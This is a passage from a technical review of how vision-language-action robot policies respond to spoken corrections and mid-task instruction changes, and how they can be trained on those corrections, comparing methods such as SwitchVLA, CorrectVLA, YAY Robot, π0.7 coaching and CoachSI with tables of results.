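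CAS can also produce training data. The researchers collected successful runs made with CAS and trained π0.5 on the part of each run after the switch. After two rounds, π0.5 succeeded in 46.7% of switches at step 40 without steering, up from 28.9%. Training on the same number of successful runs made without CAS helped less, perhaps because those runs included more missed grasps and detours.

### Training the robot to switch

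Recording people as they switch between tasks would address the cause directly, but the number of task pairs grows quickly. Ten tasks give 90 ordered pairs, and the switch can come at any moment. Two groups therefore used ordinary demonstrations to create the missing examples.

*SwitchVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) pairs moments from each demonstration with the instruction for a different task. If the gripper is touching an object, the policy's correct output is the recorded movements in reverse, so that the robot puts the object back. Otherwise, it is a direct movement to the new task's usual starting position. The policy also receives the previous instruction and an estimate of whether the gripper is in contact with something.

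This fits the diagnosis well, because returning to a starting position puts the robot back where the images are familiar and the words have the most influence.

The method needs no recordings of switches, but it does need contact labels. Li and colleagues made these by combining GPT-4o's answers about wrist-camera images with the gripper's opening. People checked a sample from the real robots and found that 80.7% of the labels were correct, which was apparently good enough. The results below compare SwitchVLA with π0 when the new instruction came before contact, during contact or after the first task.

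| Setting | Policy | No switch | Before contact | During contact | After the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0 | 92.3% | 40.7% | 8.3% | 10.2% |
| Simulation | SwitchVLA | 93.0% | 93.5% | 50.9% | 68.7% |
| First real workstation | π0 | 97.9% | 50.1% | 0% | 32.0% |
| First real workstation | SwitchVLA | 95.9% | 99.3% | 95.1% | 75.0% |
| Second real workstation | π0 | 100% | 75.0% | 0% | 64.6% |
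| Second real workstation | SwitchVLA | 100% | 95.1% | 96.5% | 94.4% |

The comparison during contact is biased towards SwitchVLA, because a switch counted as successful only if the robot first dealt with the old task in the way SwitchVLA prescribes, and π0 was not trained to put objects back. The comparison before contact is fairer, and SwitchVLA was clearly better there too.

When the robot has just picked up a bowl and the user says "that's not trash", putting the bowl back is the right response. Putting it back is less useful if the user says "put it in the sink instead", because the robot would then have to pick it up again. Reversing the robot's movements also can't undo some actions, such as spilling nuts onto the table. Li and colleagues acknowledge that three fixed responses (continue, reverse, or go to the next starting position) may be too few when the user's intention is ambiguous.

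Chen, Tian and colleagues connect the two tasks more directly. They divide each demonstration into three stages: before the grasp, carrying the object, and placing it. Their system takes a point in one task, finds the nearest point at the same stage of another, joins the two with a short straight movement, and continues with the new task. The policy learns from the resulting recordings how to follow the new instruction when the robot is near the old object. Because the stages match, a robot carrying a bowl to the shelf can learn to take it to the sink without putting it down.

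The system can use conditional mutual information to choose where these bridges start, concentrating on states where the instruction has little effect. In simulation, the system also runs the retrained policy, keeps its successful switches and trains on those as well. The full method raised the success rate after a switch on LIBERO-Goal by 10 or 11 percentage points (the paper gives both figures).

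They also tested the bridges in a real kitchen set-up with an oven, a drawer, a shelf and a sink, without the extra round of training. The reported success rate for switches was 73% with the bridges, 33% for the same π0.5 model trained on ordinary demonstrations of the four tasks, and 7% for the model before any training on them. The results listed for the five individual switches average 84%, 40% and 24% respectively, so the overall figures must weight the trials differently. Either way, the bridges roughly doubled the success rate achieved with ordinary demonstrations.

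Training on the demonstrations without bridges raised π0.5's success on single tasks to 90% but made it worse at one switch. When the robot was about to close the oven and the instruction changed to putting a bowl on the shelf, the original model succeeded every time and the newly trained one never did. The rates are all multiples of 20%, which suggests about five trials per switch, so the difference could partly be chance. But it is what one would expect if training on separate tasks teaches a policy to rely on the image.

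*DERAIL* compares its method with an adapted version of ReSteer on the same simulated switches. For switches at step 25, π0.5 succeeded 34.4% of the time unaided, 38.9% after training on bridges and 44.4% with CAS. For switches at step 40, ReSteer's full method reached 31.1%, while two rounds of training on CAS runs reached 46.7%.

In this comparison, the researchers gave ReSteer only 148 short bridging movements to cover 90 pairs of tasks, fewer than two per pair, whereas Chen, Tian and colleagues had collected 50 per pair for one of their own experiments. The researchers set this limit to match the amount of data CAS used, which is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't show how well ReSteer works with more data.

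YAY Robot's bag-packing data would be a much harder case for either kind of training. Its 1,054 commands form over a million ordered pairs, although many of them are near-duplicates. Also, all three remedies have been tested only on switches between complete, known tasks. A user who says "a bit to the left" wants a much smaller change, and the arm could make it while still following most of its old path.

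## Which mistakes a sentence can correct

Some mistakes remain even when the low-level policy responds to every new command. Testing the policy with a person giving the commands should show how many remain, but the tests of YAY Robot and Hi Robot had opposite results.

Shi and colleagues called YAY Robot's performance "far from perfect" when people corrected it live, and concluded that the low-level policy was limiting the robot. In tests of Hi Robot, the low-level policy carried out an expert's typed commands "nearly flawlessly", so they attributed most of that robot's failures to the choice of commands.

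### Why the two tests disagree

Part of the difference comes from the scoring. YAY Robot failed the last stage of bag packing if it dropped one object. Hi Robot's task progress score gives credit for each object, so a trial with one mistake still earns most of the marks.

Averaging YAY Robot's success rates for one, two and three items converts its results roughly to the same scale. With live corrections, it packed 53–73% of the objects, although it completed the whole task in only 25–50% of trials. The gummy-bear task allows a more direct comparison, because Shi and colleagues counted how many of the 12 bears came off the plate. With corrections, 85% did, close to the 89% average progress with Hi Robot's expert.

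A robot can also fail many tasks even if it averages 89% success on individual steps. For example, if it places each of six sandwich ingredients correctly 89% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole sandwich right only about half the time.

Bag packing also needs more precision than Hi Robot's tasks, because the tape holder barely fits into its bag. Hi Robot's arms had to handle delicate food and grasp plates by the edge, but placing a slice of cheese a centimetre off doesn't ruin a sandwich.

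The low-level policies were very different too. YAY Robot used a modified ACT, while Hi Robot used π0, which builds on a pretrained VLM. Hu and colleagues found that changing the low-level policy had a big effect on a two-policy robot, and larger policies did better. A version fine-tuned on simulated tasks did badly, probably because the extra training made it worse at following slightly reworded instructions.

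Finally, YAY Robot's non-expert operators spoke only when something went wrong, so the high-level policy still chose many of the commands. In contrast, Hi Robot's expert chose every command, picking the ones most likely to work.

No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes. But the two robots also needed different kinds of help. Hi Robot's tasks were hard largely because the robot had to work out which objects the user wanted moved, something a person can do easily. In bag packing, it's obvious where the sponge goes, and the difficulty is physically getting it into the bag.

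### Four kinds of failure

*What Can One Sentence Fix?* separates these kinds of mistake. The researchers tested OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, both trained on the same 40 tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, on 90 others, which used 74 different instructions. OpenVLA-OFT failed at least once on 73 of the instructions and π0.5 on 60, which makes 133 failing pairs of instruction and model. One person sorted the pairs into four classes.

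| Class | What goes wrong | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | The policy misreads a relative description, such as "the middle bowl" | 47% | 50% |
| Perception failure | It picks the wrong object although the instruction names the right one | 25% | 22% |
| Execution misalignment | It reaches the right target but moves too far, not far enough, or with the wrong force | 23% | 22% |
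| Multi-step planning | It completes the first step and abandons the second | 5% | 7% |

"The middle bowl" meant the middle one in a row on the table, but the policy took the bowl in the middle of the camera image. Some failures like this may happen because the policy ignores the instruction rather than misreads it. The researchers note that policies trained on LIBERO often ignore instructions.

The two models had learned from the same tasks, which makes their close match less surprising. The shares count instructions, not attempts, so an instruction that failed once counts as much as one that failed every time. Only one annotator assigned the classes, so it is unknown how often a second person would have chosen the same class.

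### Turning a sentence into a push

CorrectVLA is a method for correcting execution misalignment only. A person watches a video of a failed attempt and writes one sentence about it, and the software applies that sentence to later attempts at the same task. Because the robot has already finished, the person isn't interrupting it. Their reaction time doesn't matter, and they can say exactly when the arm should have moved differently.

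At each step, the policy outputs an action a made up of seven numbers. Three move the gripper along the x, y and z axes, three rotate it, and one opens or closes it. CorrectVLA leaves the policy unchanged and adds a bias δ to its output:

a_corrected = a + δ

Suppose the person writes "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model, GPT-5 mini, converts this into four values:

| Part of the correction | Value |
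|---|---|
| Axis | z (vertical) |
| Sign | −1 (down) |
| Size | "more" |
| Time window | 1.0 to 2.0 seconds |

The size can be "slightly", "more" or "much". These stand for 30–50%, 50–80% and 80–100% of the largest step the controller allows, and GPT-5 mini picks a number within the range. The researchers set the ranges after a few trials in simulation. If the sentence has several clauses, the bias on a given axis at time t is

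δ(t) = Σ_k w_k φ_k(t)

Here w_k is the signed size of clause k, and φ_k rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 within the clause's time window. If GPT-5 mini picks 60% for "more", w is −0.6. One second into the attempt, the software starts adding a downward push, which grows to 60% of the largest step and falls to zero by the end of the next second. The policy keeps running throughout and finishes the task by itself.

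The bias is the same whatever the cameras show, so it can correct only distance or force. It can lower a gripper that always closes just above a bowl. It can't carry out a correction such as "the other bowl", because that bowl may be somewhere else next time, and the policy would still be aiming for the first one when the push ended. A one-second push also can't supply a missing step.

Even a distance error has to recur at about the same time and by about the same amount for a sentence to correct it. In ten failed attempts to put a black bowl in the top drawer, the arm got stuck in the same way each time, and the correction fixed nine of them. It did worst on closing the top drawer, where every attempt failed differently.

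### How many failures the push rescued

The researchers tested CorrectVLA with π0.5 in simulation and on a real arm. In simulation, they applied each correction only to attempts that had already failed.

| Test | Success without correction | Success with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, the 40 training tasks | 93.1% | 96.3% (65 of 139 failures recovered) |
| Simulation, the 90 new tasks | 27.1% | 34.4% (33 of 328 failures recovered) |
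| Real arm, familiar object, two conditions | 10/30 in each | 30/30 in each |
| Real arm, new object | 2/30 | 24/30 |
| Real arm, folding a shirt and stacking boxes | 0/30 | 0/30 |

Execution misalignment accounted for 64 of the 328 failures on new tasks, and most of the 328 belonged to the other three classes. CorrectVLA recovered about half of those 64 with corrections for only four instructions.

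The real arm suited the method very well because the researchers had moved its base, which made it miss its grasps in a consistent way. Each condition had three runs of ten trials. For each failing run, the person spent 40 to 80 seconds writing one correction, which the robot used in all ten trials. In shirt folding and box stacking, the policy never got beyond the first step, so a better-judged movement didn't help.

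Retrying only the failed attempts makes the simulated results look better than they would be in ordinary use, because a correction can also spoil an attempt that would have succeeded. The net change in the success rate is

Δ = p · ρ − (1 − p) · β

where p is the failure rate without the correction, ρ is the proportion of those failures that the correction rescues, and β is the proportion of successes that it breaks. For one task, putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door, the researchers applied the correction to all 50 attempts. It rescued five of the nine failures but broke eight of the 41 successes:

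Δ = 0.18 × 5/9 − 0.82 × 8/41 = −0.06

The success rate fell from 82% to 76%. A robot would therefore have to predict that an attempt would fail before applying this correction, or wait until it had failed and start again. The results on the real arm are stronger evidence because the correction was used on every trial.

Some of the simulated recoveries may also have been luck. The policy's output is partly random, so a second attempt can succeed without any correction, and the researchers didn't test plain retries. They also gave GPT-5 mini the failure videos and let it write its own corrections, with up to ten attempts per failure. It recovered none of them, which suggests that lucky recoveries were rare, unless its corrections were bad enough to prevent them.

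The same model could convert a person's sentence into numbers, so its difficulty was judging from the video how large the miss was and when it happened. A larger model or a better prompt might help, but the researchers doubt that a stronger model alone would be enough. They cite tests in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot directly and often seemed to interpret the task correctly but misjudged the lift height, the approach angle or the timing of a correction.

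The researchers wrote all the human corrections themselves. They knew how the controller would respond to "more" and had watched this policy fail many times. No one has yet tested whether an ordinary user can judge a miss this well.

### Matching the remark to the mistake

More than 70% of the failing instructions needed a different target or plan. A push can't change either, but a high-level policy can, as Hi Robot's did with the bowl.

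A high-level policy can also help with abandoned steps by giving the robot one step at a time. In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested π0.5 and two other models on tasks with every action, object and destination spelled out. The robots were more reliable when they received the steps separately than all in one prompt. Returning the arm to its home position between steps also helped.

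Users sometimes correct a robot that is completing its task successfully but in a way they dislike. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), participants typed corrections to teach a robot preferences such as keeping coffee away from electronics. These corrections changed the robot's learned reward, which scores how good each possible path is. Such a preference can apply to the whole path, unlike a one-second push on the robot.

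| Mistake | Example of a remark | What can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood description | "No, the middle one on the table" | A high-level policy that names the right object or marks it in the image |
| Wrong object | "That's the can, I asked for milk" | The same; marking the object may work if the low-level policy confuses the names |
| Wrong distance or force | "A bit lower" | A movement command the low-level policy has learned, or a bias |
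| Abandoned step | "You still have to close it" | A high-level policy that issues the missing step |
| Unwanted path | "Keep the coffee away from the laptop" | A change to the planner's costs or the learned reward |
| Missing skill | "Pour it into the cup", to a robot that has only learned to pick and place | Nothing said during the task; the robot needs more training |

For corrections that the table lists as relying on a high-level policy, the low-level policy still has to follow the new command, and it may fail to if the arm is already close to the old object.

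### Finding words that the policy follows

A low-level policy may have the right skill but respond to only some ways of asking for it. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) leave the VLA unchanged and train a small VLM to choose its instructions, trying different wordings on the robot to find ones that work.

The search starts from videos of the robot at work. One model describes each step, and the small VLM learns to produce similar descriptions from the camera images. GPT-5.4 then writes 16 variations of the full instruction sequence for a task, changing the verbs, the object names or both. The robot tries all 16, and the small VLM trains on the sequence that raises the success rate most.

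This search takes too long for a robot to run while a user waits. On the real arm, Jeong and colleagues ran each of the 16 sequences ten times, then the best eight another 20 times each, for a total of 320 attempts per task.

Rewording an instruction can also make the robot perform worse, especially in unfamiliar scenes. Jeong and colleagues therefore trained a second component, the improvement head, to estimate how much the rewording would change the success rate, based on the first image and the original instruction. If the estimate is too low, the robot keeps the original instruction.

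To decide what counts as too low, they collected cases in which rewording had done harm and sorted them by the improvement head's estimates. The threshold is the k-th lowest estimate, where

k = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉

Here m is the number of harmful cases, α is the acceptable error rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 harmful cases and an α of 0.1, k is 18. A new harmful case is equally likely to fall at any of 20 places in the order, and only two are above the threshold. The system therefore uses harmful wording in at most 10% of the cases where rewording would do harm. This technique, called conformal prediction, guarantees that limit only if new situations resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

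| Measure | Threshold of zero | Calibrated threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful rewordings used, simulation | 38.9% | 9.3% |
| Harmful rewordings used, real arm | 61.1% | 2.2% |
| Helpful rewordings used, simulation | 70.2% | 67.8% |
| Helpful rewordings used, real arm | 100% | 99.6% |

The effect on overall success was smaller. In simulation, the robot succeeded 70.9% of the time when it always used the new wording, 75.0% with a threshold of zero and 76.0% with a calibrated threshold. So most of the improvement came from being able to refuse the new wording, and calibrating the threshold added little.

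Updating the instruction during the task also helped. The success rate was 75.0% when the VLM reworded the instruction as the scene changed, compared with 71.3% when one rewording was chosen at the start and kept. In one trial on the real arm, a person took a green cube out of the blue basket after the robot had put it there. With the original instruction, the robot picked the cube up again and put it in the orange basket. When the small VLM changed the instruction to "Put the green block in the blue bin", the robot recovered.

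Jeong and colleagues didn't test voice interruptions, and their small VLM receives only the images and the original task. In a system like Hi Robot, the high-level policy could first identify what the user wants, and their method could then choose wording that the arm follows. They didn't test that arrangement, and they acknowledge that language isn't always the best way to control a VLA.

### How untrained people phrase and time their remarks

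People don't naturally speak in the short, complete commands that robots learn from. Xu and Wu showed participants videos of tasks and asked them to write the instruction they would give another person. As the tasks grew longer, people combined several steps into one phrase and relied more on the listener being able to see the scene.

Xu and Wu measure how much an instruction leaves out by counting the action, object and destination of every step. "Put the yellow mug and the blue cup away" describes two steps, which makes six items, but it omits both destinations, so its coverage is four out of six. The models did fairly well with descriptions they had to match to the scene, such as "the bin on the left". They did much worse when the instruction left out part of the task or didn't separate the steps, particularly in complex tasks.

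The participants wrote opening instructions. Corrections probably leave out even more, because the speaker and the robot are already in the middle of the task.

People may adopt the robot's vocabulary if it speaks first. In *Interactive Visual Grounding of Referring Expressions for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), a robot asked 16 participants whether it had found the right object, and they had to direct it to a different one. About 79% of their corrections mirrored the robot's wording. When it asked about the apple "on the bottom right", a user answered "no, the apple on the top left". A few participants said they wouldn't have used such descriptions without hearing the question. A robot could use this tendency by describing its actions in words its low-level policy can follow.

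Some corrections tell the robot how to do something rather than how far to move. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) gives "grasp the cup from the top" as an example of what a participant might say after watching a failure. One sentence like this can replace a series of small adjustments. Cui and colleagues warn that such a series can be frustratingly slow and may not be enough when the arm has to move in three or more ways at once.

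When people speak up depends on the task. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) studied people who adjusted a robot by speech while it scratched, fed or bathed someone. They tended to watch first, make frequent changes when the task was about 15–30% complete, and make smaller ones later. In scratching and bathing, participants typically made over 80% of their changes before the task was 65% complete. In feeding, they kept asking for more speed until near the end.

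*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) draws on a larger study in which 120 people watched a robot fit shapes into matching holes and could intervene in its motion at any time. They made 3,585 corrections over 7,435 attempts, and their first corrections came in every phase of the movement. They didn't use speech, which would have taken longer. If spoken corrections are spread out in the same way, many will arrive when the gripper is already close to the wrong hole, where low-level policies respond least to a new command.

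## Training the robot on recorded corrections

When someone tells YAY Robot to "move a bit to the left", the correction fixes one grasp. Unless the robot learns from it, the gripper will probably miss the next sponge in the same way, and the person will have to repeat the correction. Each correction provides training data by pairing camera images of the robot going wrong with a sentence saying how to recover. Several groups have trained robots on pairs like these, and their methods differ mostly in which part of the robot the training changes.

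### Learning from the robot's own mistakes

Demonstrations record a competent operator, so they contain few of the awkward positions that an imperfect robot gets into. After one small error, the robot sees images unlike those it trained on, which makes a second error more likely. If a policy errs with probability ε at each step in familiar situations, the expected number of errors over a task of T steps can grow as fast as εT². With ε = 1% and T = 100, that is 100 errors, or one at every step.

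DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is a training procedure that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011 to deal with this problem. After some initial training on demonstrations, it repeats a cycle:

1. Run the current policy and record the situations it reaches.
2. Have an expert give the right action for each of them.
3. Add the answers to all the earlier data and retrain.

The expert's answers now cover the robot's mistakes too. If errors are easy to recover from, the expected number of errors grows roughly in proportion to εT, which is about one in the same example.

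The second step is hard to carry out on a robot arm. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) write in *BEE* that DAgger needs an expert who is always available to supply actions. A person would have to look at thousands of images and state the correct joint movements for each. In the human-gated version, HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot, takes over when they judge that it needs help, and hands back control afterwards. The person supplies actions only during these takeovers, but must still be able to drive the arm.

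### What YAY Robot learns from a remark

Shi and colleagues apply HG-DAgger one level up. The learner is YAY Robot's high-level policy, whose "actions" are commands in words, so the expert can supply the right action by saying it. When a user interrupts, the system stores the recent images together with the user's sentence. It stores no arm movements, because the low-level policy stays frozen, meaning that its weights don't change. After each round of use, the high-level policy trains again:

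π_H^(n+1) = Post-Training(π_H^(n), D ∪ D_corr^(1) ∪ … ∪ D_corr^(n))

Here π_H^(n) and π_H^(n+1) are the high-level policy before and after the n-th round of fine-tuning, D is the original set of teleoperated recordings, and D_corr^(i) is the set of corrections from round i. The symbol ∪ means that the sets are pooled. The training objective is the same as before, so the policy learns to give a high probability to what the person said, given the camera images at that moment. Keeping D in the training data presumably stops the policy from forgetting the ordinary steps while it learns the corrections.

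YAY Robot also saves the two seconds before each interruption. Suppose the gripper starts to close beside a sponge and the person says "stop" two seconds later. If the system kept only the images from "stop" onwards, the high-level policy would learn to command "move to the left" when the arm was standing still next to the sponge. When the robot works alone, the arm might never stand still there because nobody would halt it. The earlier images show the bad approach itself, which will happen again. The fixed two seconds are a compromise, since a person who reacts faster than that will attach the correction to some images from before anything had gone wrong.

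Shi and colleagues had deleted the operators' mistakes from the original recordings so that the low-level policy wouldn't copy them. But the high-level policy outputs only words, and it uses the sight of a mistake to choose the right ones.

### Results of the fine-tuning

The corrections added only a small amount of data. For each task, the table shows the smallest and largest gains in success rate across the stages, in percentage points over the original robot.

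| Task | Rounds | Correction segments | Size relative to the original data | Gain with a person correcting live | Gain after fine-tuning, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag packing | 3 | 2,028 | 5% | 25–50 | 20–45 |
| Trail mix | 3 | 292 | 4% | 30–45 | 15–20 |
| Plate cleaning | 2 | 348 | 11% | 15–25 | 15–25 |

The paper's introduction again presents the smallest and largest gains, 15 and 45 percentage points, as a rise "from 15% to 45%". The actual success rates are the original rates plus the gains. The robot had never packed all three items by itself, and after fine-tuning it did so in 20–45% of trials. In plate cleaning, the success rate for removing the gummy bears must have risen from 60% to 85%, the same as with a person correcting. For bag packing, Shi and colleagues also show that success improved with each round and approached the level the robot reached with live corrections.

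They conclude that live correction is "not far above" the fine-tuned policy. That is fair for two of the tasks, but in trail mix the robot kept only about half of the benefit of live correction. With all three ingredients, it succeeded in 35–40% of trials alone and 50–65% with a person speaking. The trail mix corrections may have been too few to learn from, since 19 of the 36 different commands occurred only once or twice. Some were also warnings, given before the robot could pour nuts onto the table, and to learn these the policy has to recognise a problem before it happens.

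The clearest evidence that the training worked was the commands the robot gave itself. Before fine-tuning, the high-level policy rarely issued corrections. Afterwards it commanded "open the gripper wider" before trying a grasp again, "rotate the right gripper clockwise" to get an object into the bag, and "wiggle" when something caught on the opening. On the plate-cleaning task, it gave fewer general wiping commands and more for the left, right and bottom of the plate, and the sponge covered more of the surface.

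This evidence matters because the success rates compare the fine-tuned policy only with the policy before fine-tuning. More training of any kind might have helped a little, but it probably would not have led the policy to produce the users' own corrections at suitable moments.

The high-level policy learned only when to use movements that the arm could already make, so this kind of training can't make the robot perform much better than it does with live correction. The update rule also treats every stored sentence as the right command for similar images. This works for a correction like "open the gripper wider", but not necessarily for one that expresses a single user's preferences for trail mix.

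### Talking a robot through a new task

YAY Robot's users corrected the robot during a task it had already learned. With π0.7, a VLA released in April 2026, Physical Intelligence used speech to teach tasks for which it had collected no demonstrations. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a person coaching the robot through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". Other tasks included emptying an air fryer and toasting a bagel, and some needed up to five minutes of interaction.

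Coaching works only if the low-level policy follows the instructions. The earlier models π0.5 and π0.6 did very poorly when people coached them through the same tasks as π0.7. π0.7 trained on more detailed descriptions of each step, along with information such as how fast and how well the robot performed it. It could also take in a generated picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, and coaching worked better with these pictures.

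The team then used the coaching sessions as training data, pairing the camera images with what the person said next. They fine-tuned a copy of π0.7 on these pairs as a high-level policy, which receives the robot's observations, the overall task and the instructions given so far, and outputs the next instruction. That policy then directs π0.7 in place of the person. YAY Robot's high-level policy had only a few seconds of images to work from. Adding the history of instructions helps the policy distinguish moments that look alike, such as a closed air fryer before and after the potato goes in.

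Ai and colleagues report that on five tasks, the robot working alone could "roughly match" its performance with live coaching. They scored each task by the steps completed, so loading the air fryer earns one point each for opening it, picking up the potato, putting it in and closing the door. In tests of unfamiliar tasks and unfamiliar combinations of task and robot, success rates were typically 60–80%, compared with over 90% for many familiar tasks.

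In DAgger's terms, these coaching sessions are closer to demonstrations than to corrections. The person chose every command, so the recordings mainly show situations that follow from good commands. If the new high-level policy chooses a bad command and the robot ends up in a different situation, the coaching data may be of little help. A natural next step would be to collect corrections like YAY Robot's while the new policy is choosing the commands.

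### What changed between 5% and 95%

BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can…* quotes a Physical Intelligence researcher on an early air fryer experiment that succeeded 5% of the time. The success rate rose to 95% after the team spent about half an hour refining how it explained the task to the model.

The researcher was talking about prompt engineering, and the wording changed between the two figures. The figures don't compare the robot before and after training on its coaching sessions, so they don't show the effect of learning from coaching. Neither figure appears in the paper. The anecdote is more useful as a warning about how people phrase tasks. If the model's developers can start at 5% because they phrase the task badly, an ordinary user could easily do the same and conclude that the robot lacks the skill.

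The air fryer may also not have been entirely new to the model. Physical Intelligence's announcement of the model, *π0.7* (2026), reports that a search of the training data found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, as well as material from DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. The company says these look quite different from its own experiment. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in the DROID video, an arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a potato.

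When told only to load a sweet potato into the air fryer, the robot completed part of the task after a few false starts but couldn't finish it. Coaching therefore seems to have supplied the order and timing of the steps, while most of the movements came from somewhere in the training data. The person didn't need to teleoperate the arm, which saves work, but the results don't show that talking can teach an arm a movement it has never made.

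### Replacing the human coach

Coaching a robot through every new task still takes a person's time. *CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a VLM as the coach instead, then trains the policy on the coached behaviour so that it no longer needs a coach or a high-level policy.

An initial test of how robots fail at long tasks used a vision-language-action model (VLA) and a world-action model in simulated kitchens. Both were fairly reliable at single skills, with success rates of 86.2% for the VLA and 79.2% for the world-action model, but they often stalled in tasks that combined several skills. In 97% of the runs that continued from a stall under the original instruction, the robot completed nothing further in the next 320 steps.

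The researchers restored 500 of these stalled moments and replaced the task instruction with the correct next step, such as "Turn on the front right burner of the stove." This made the robot 4.6 times as likely to complete the next part of the task. The improvement depended on naming the correct step. Rephrasing the original instruction had almost no effect, and naming the wrong step made the robot less likely to finish the task than leaving the instruction unchanged.

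Tao and colleagues overstate the result when they say that one such instruction "resolves the stall". The rate rose by 10.5 percentage points, so it must have gone from about 3% to about 13%. In most cases the robot stayed stuck for at least the next 320 steps after receiving the right instruction.

### How CoachSI trains on the coached runs

For each task, CoachSI has a list of possible next steps, worded like the single-skill instructions the policy can follow. At the end of every action chunk, a frozen VLM, Qwen3.8-27B, uses the camera images to pick the first unfinished step on the list. The VLM gives the policy that step as its instruction and never outputs movements itself. Once all the steps are finished, it gives the policy the original task instruction.

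The system keeps only the runs that succeed. It then replaces all the coach's instructions in those runs with the original task instruction, a technique called hindsight relabelling:

D_coach = {(τ, g) : succ(τ, g) = 1}

Here τ is a recorded run, g is the task instruction, and succ(τ, g) is 1 if the run completed the task. In one run, the coach might have said "Pick the croissant from the plate and place it in the pan" and then named the burner. The training data pairs the same movements with the single instruction to put the croissant in the pan and turn on the stove.

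Tao and colleagues fine-tuned only the world-action model, and only part of it. They updated the attention layers that predict future video and froze the component that produces movements. The loss is

(1 − α) · E_human[L_video] + α · E_coach[L_video]

where L_video is the error in the predicted video, E is an average over the human demonstrations or the coached runs, and α is the share of training samples from the coached runs, which was 20%. The idea is that the policy already has the movements. It needs to learn what should happen next under the full instruction, and the movement component can follow from that prediction.

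To test whether the coaching mattered, the researchers trained otherwise identical policies in which the 20% came from extra human demonstrations or from the robot's uncoached successes. All the policies then attempted 18 long tasks in kitchens they hadn't seen, for 1,080 runs each.

| Policy | Success |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 47.4% |
| Original policy with the coach present | 41.9% |
| Trained on more human demonstrations | 49.4% |
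| Trained on its own uncoached successes | 51.9% |
| CoachSI, coach using camera images | 56.8% |
| CoachSI, coach using a text description of the scene | 59.3% |

The paper's headline result is 59.3%, but in that version the coach read text from the simulator describing the objects and the robot. A real robot wouldn't have this text, so the 56.8% from coaching with images is the better guide. That was 4.8 points higher than training on uncoached successes, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 9.5, so the advantage could be quite small. The gains also varied widely by task. In the version with the text description, success at filling a kettle rose from 18.3% to 70.0%, while four of the 18 tasks didn't improve.

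The robot did worse with the coach present but better after training on the successful coached runs. With the coach, it completed 28.7% of the runs in which it had failed alone. Its overall success rate still fell to 41.9%, so it must have failed in about 43% of the runs that it had previously completed. Some of that is chance, because a second uncoached attempt wouldn't always succeed either, but Tao and colleagues also found that the coach redirected runs that were going well. Training only on successes excludes the runs in which the coach caused a failure and keeps those in which it helped. A third of the 694 coached successes started from situations in which the robot had failed without help.

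The VLM coach intervened far more often than a person would, averaging 43 queries per run. People correcting YAY Robot spoke only when they saw a reason to, which avoids most of the damage from frequent interventions. A VLM coach might also do better if it stayed silent until the robot stalled.

Relabelling was essential. When the coach's instructions stayed in the training data, success was only 51.7%, about the same as with uncoached runs. During testing, the policy received only the full task instruction, so training it on the separate steps prepared it poorly.

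Relabelling could make the robot harder to interrupt later. It produces long recordings with one instruction throughout, and this pattern seems to teach policies to rely on the image and ignore a new command. The tests in the table don't show whether the trained policy still responds when someone changes the instruction halfway. CoachSI also depends on the simulator to identify which runs succeeded. In a real kitchen, a person or another model would have to do that, and any failures mistaken for successes would become training examples.

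### Which part of the robot changes

OLAF (2023), an earlier method, converts a remark into new target actions after the attempt and trains the low-level behaviour on them. According to Shi and colleagues, OLAF can't change what the robot does during the attempt, and it needs an explicit estimate of the state of the scene, whereas YAY Robot works from raw images.

RT-H (2024) uses a single policy that first predicts a movement phrase, such as "move arm forward", and then the movement itself. A person corrects the phrase, and training on these corrections improves the policy's phrase predictions. RT-H's fixed set of phrases doesn't include corrections like "use the sponge to open the bag wider", an example from Shi and colleagues.

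SRT-H (2025) applies a design like YAY Robot's to gallbladder surgery. Its high-level policy issues corrective commands as well as the next surgical step, so the robot can recover from its own movement errors. This self-correction is especially useful in surgery because a surgeon's spoken correction could easily come after a cut.

| Method | What the teacher supplies | What training changes |
|---|---|---|
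| OLAF | A remark about a failed attempt | The low-level policy, through new target actions |
| RT-H | A replacement movement phrase | The policy's choice of movement phrases |
| YAY Robot | A spoken command during the task | The high-level policy |
| π0.7 coaching | Every command for a new task | A high-level policy made from a copy of π0.7 |
| CoachSI | The next step, chosen by a VLM from a list | The policy's prediction of what happens next |

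Training only the high-level policy lets an engineer see what it has learned by reading the commands it issues, and leaves the robot's existing movements unchanged. CoachSI's trained policy is simpler to run because it doesn't need a second model to choose commands, but its new behaviour is spread across the network's weights, where nobody can read it.

If the arm can't make the movement precisely enough, better commands won't help, and the person may have to take over physically. Zhao and colleagues' BEE learns from such takeovers. It freezes a VLA and trains a small additional policy to adjust the VLA's movements. On a phone-charging task, a takeover can show the robot the right value for each of 16 joint and gripper settings, to within millimetres, which is impossible with a phrase like "a bit to the left". BEE also learns how consistent people's corrections are for each setting. It stays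 close to the human's movement where the corrections agree, and has more freedom to improve by trial and error where they vary. Success rose from 90% to 100% at plugging in the charger, from 0% to 85% at hanging up a snack packet, and from 36.7% to 90% at aligning a cloth. The drawback is that somebody has to be ready at the controls throughout training. The human intervention rate was 12.2% for the charger, 17.0% for the snack packet and 65.3% for the cloth.

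## Deciding when a past correction should apply again

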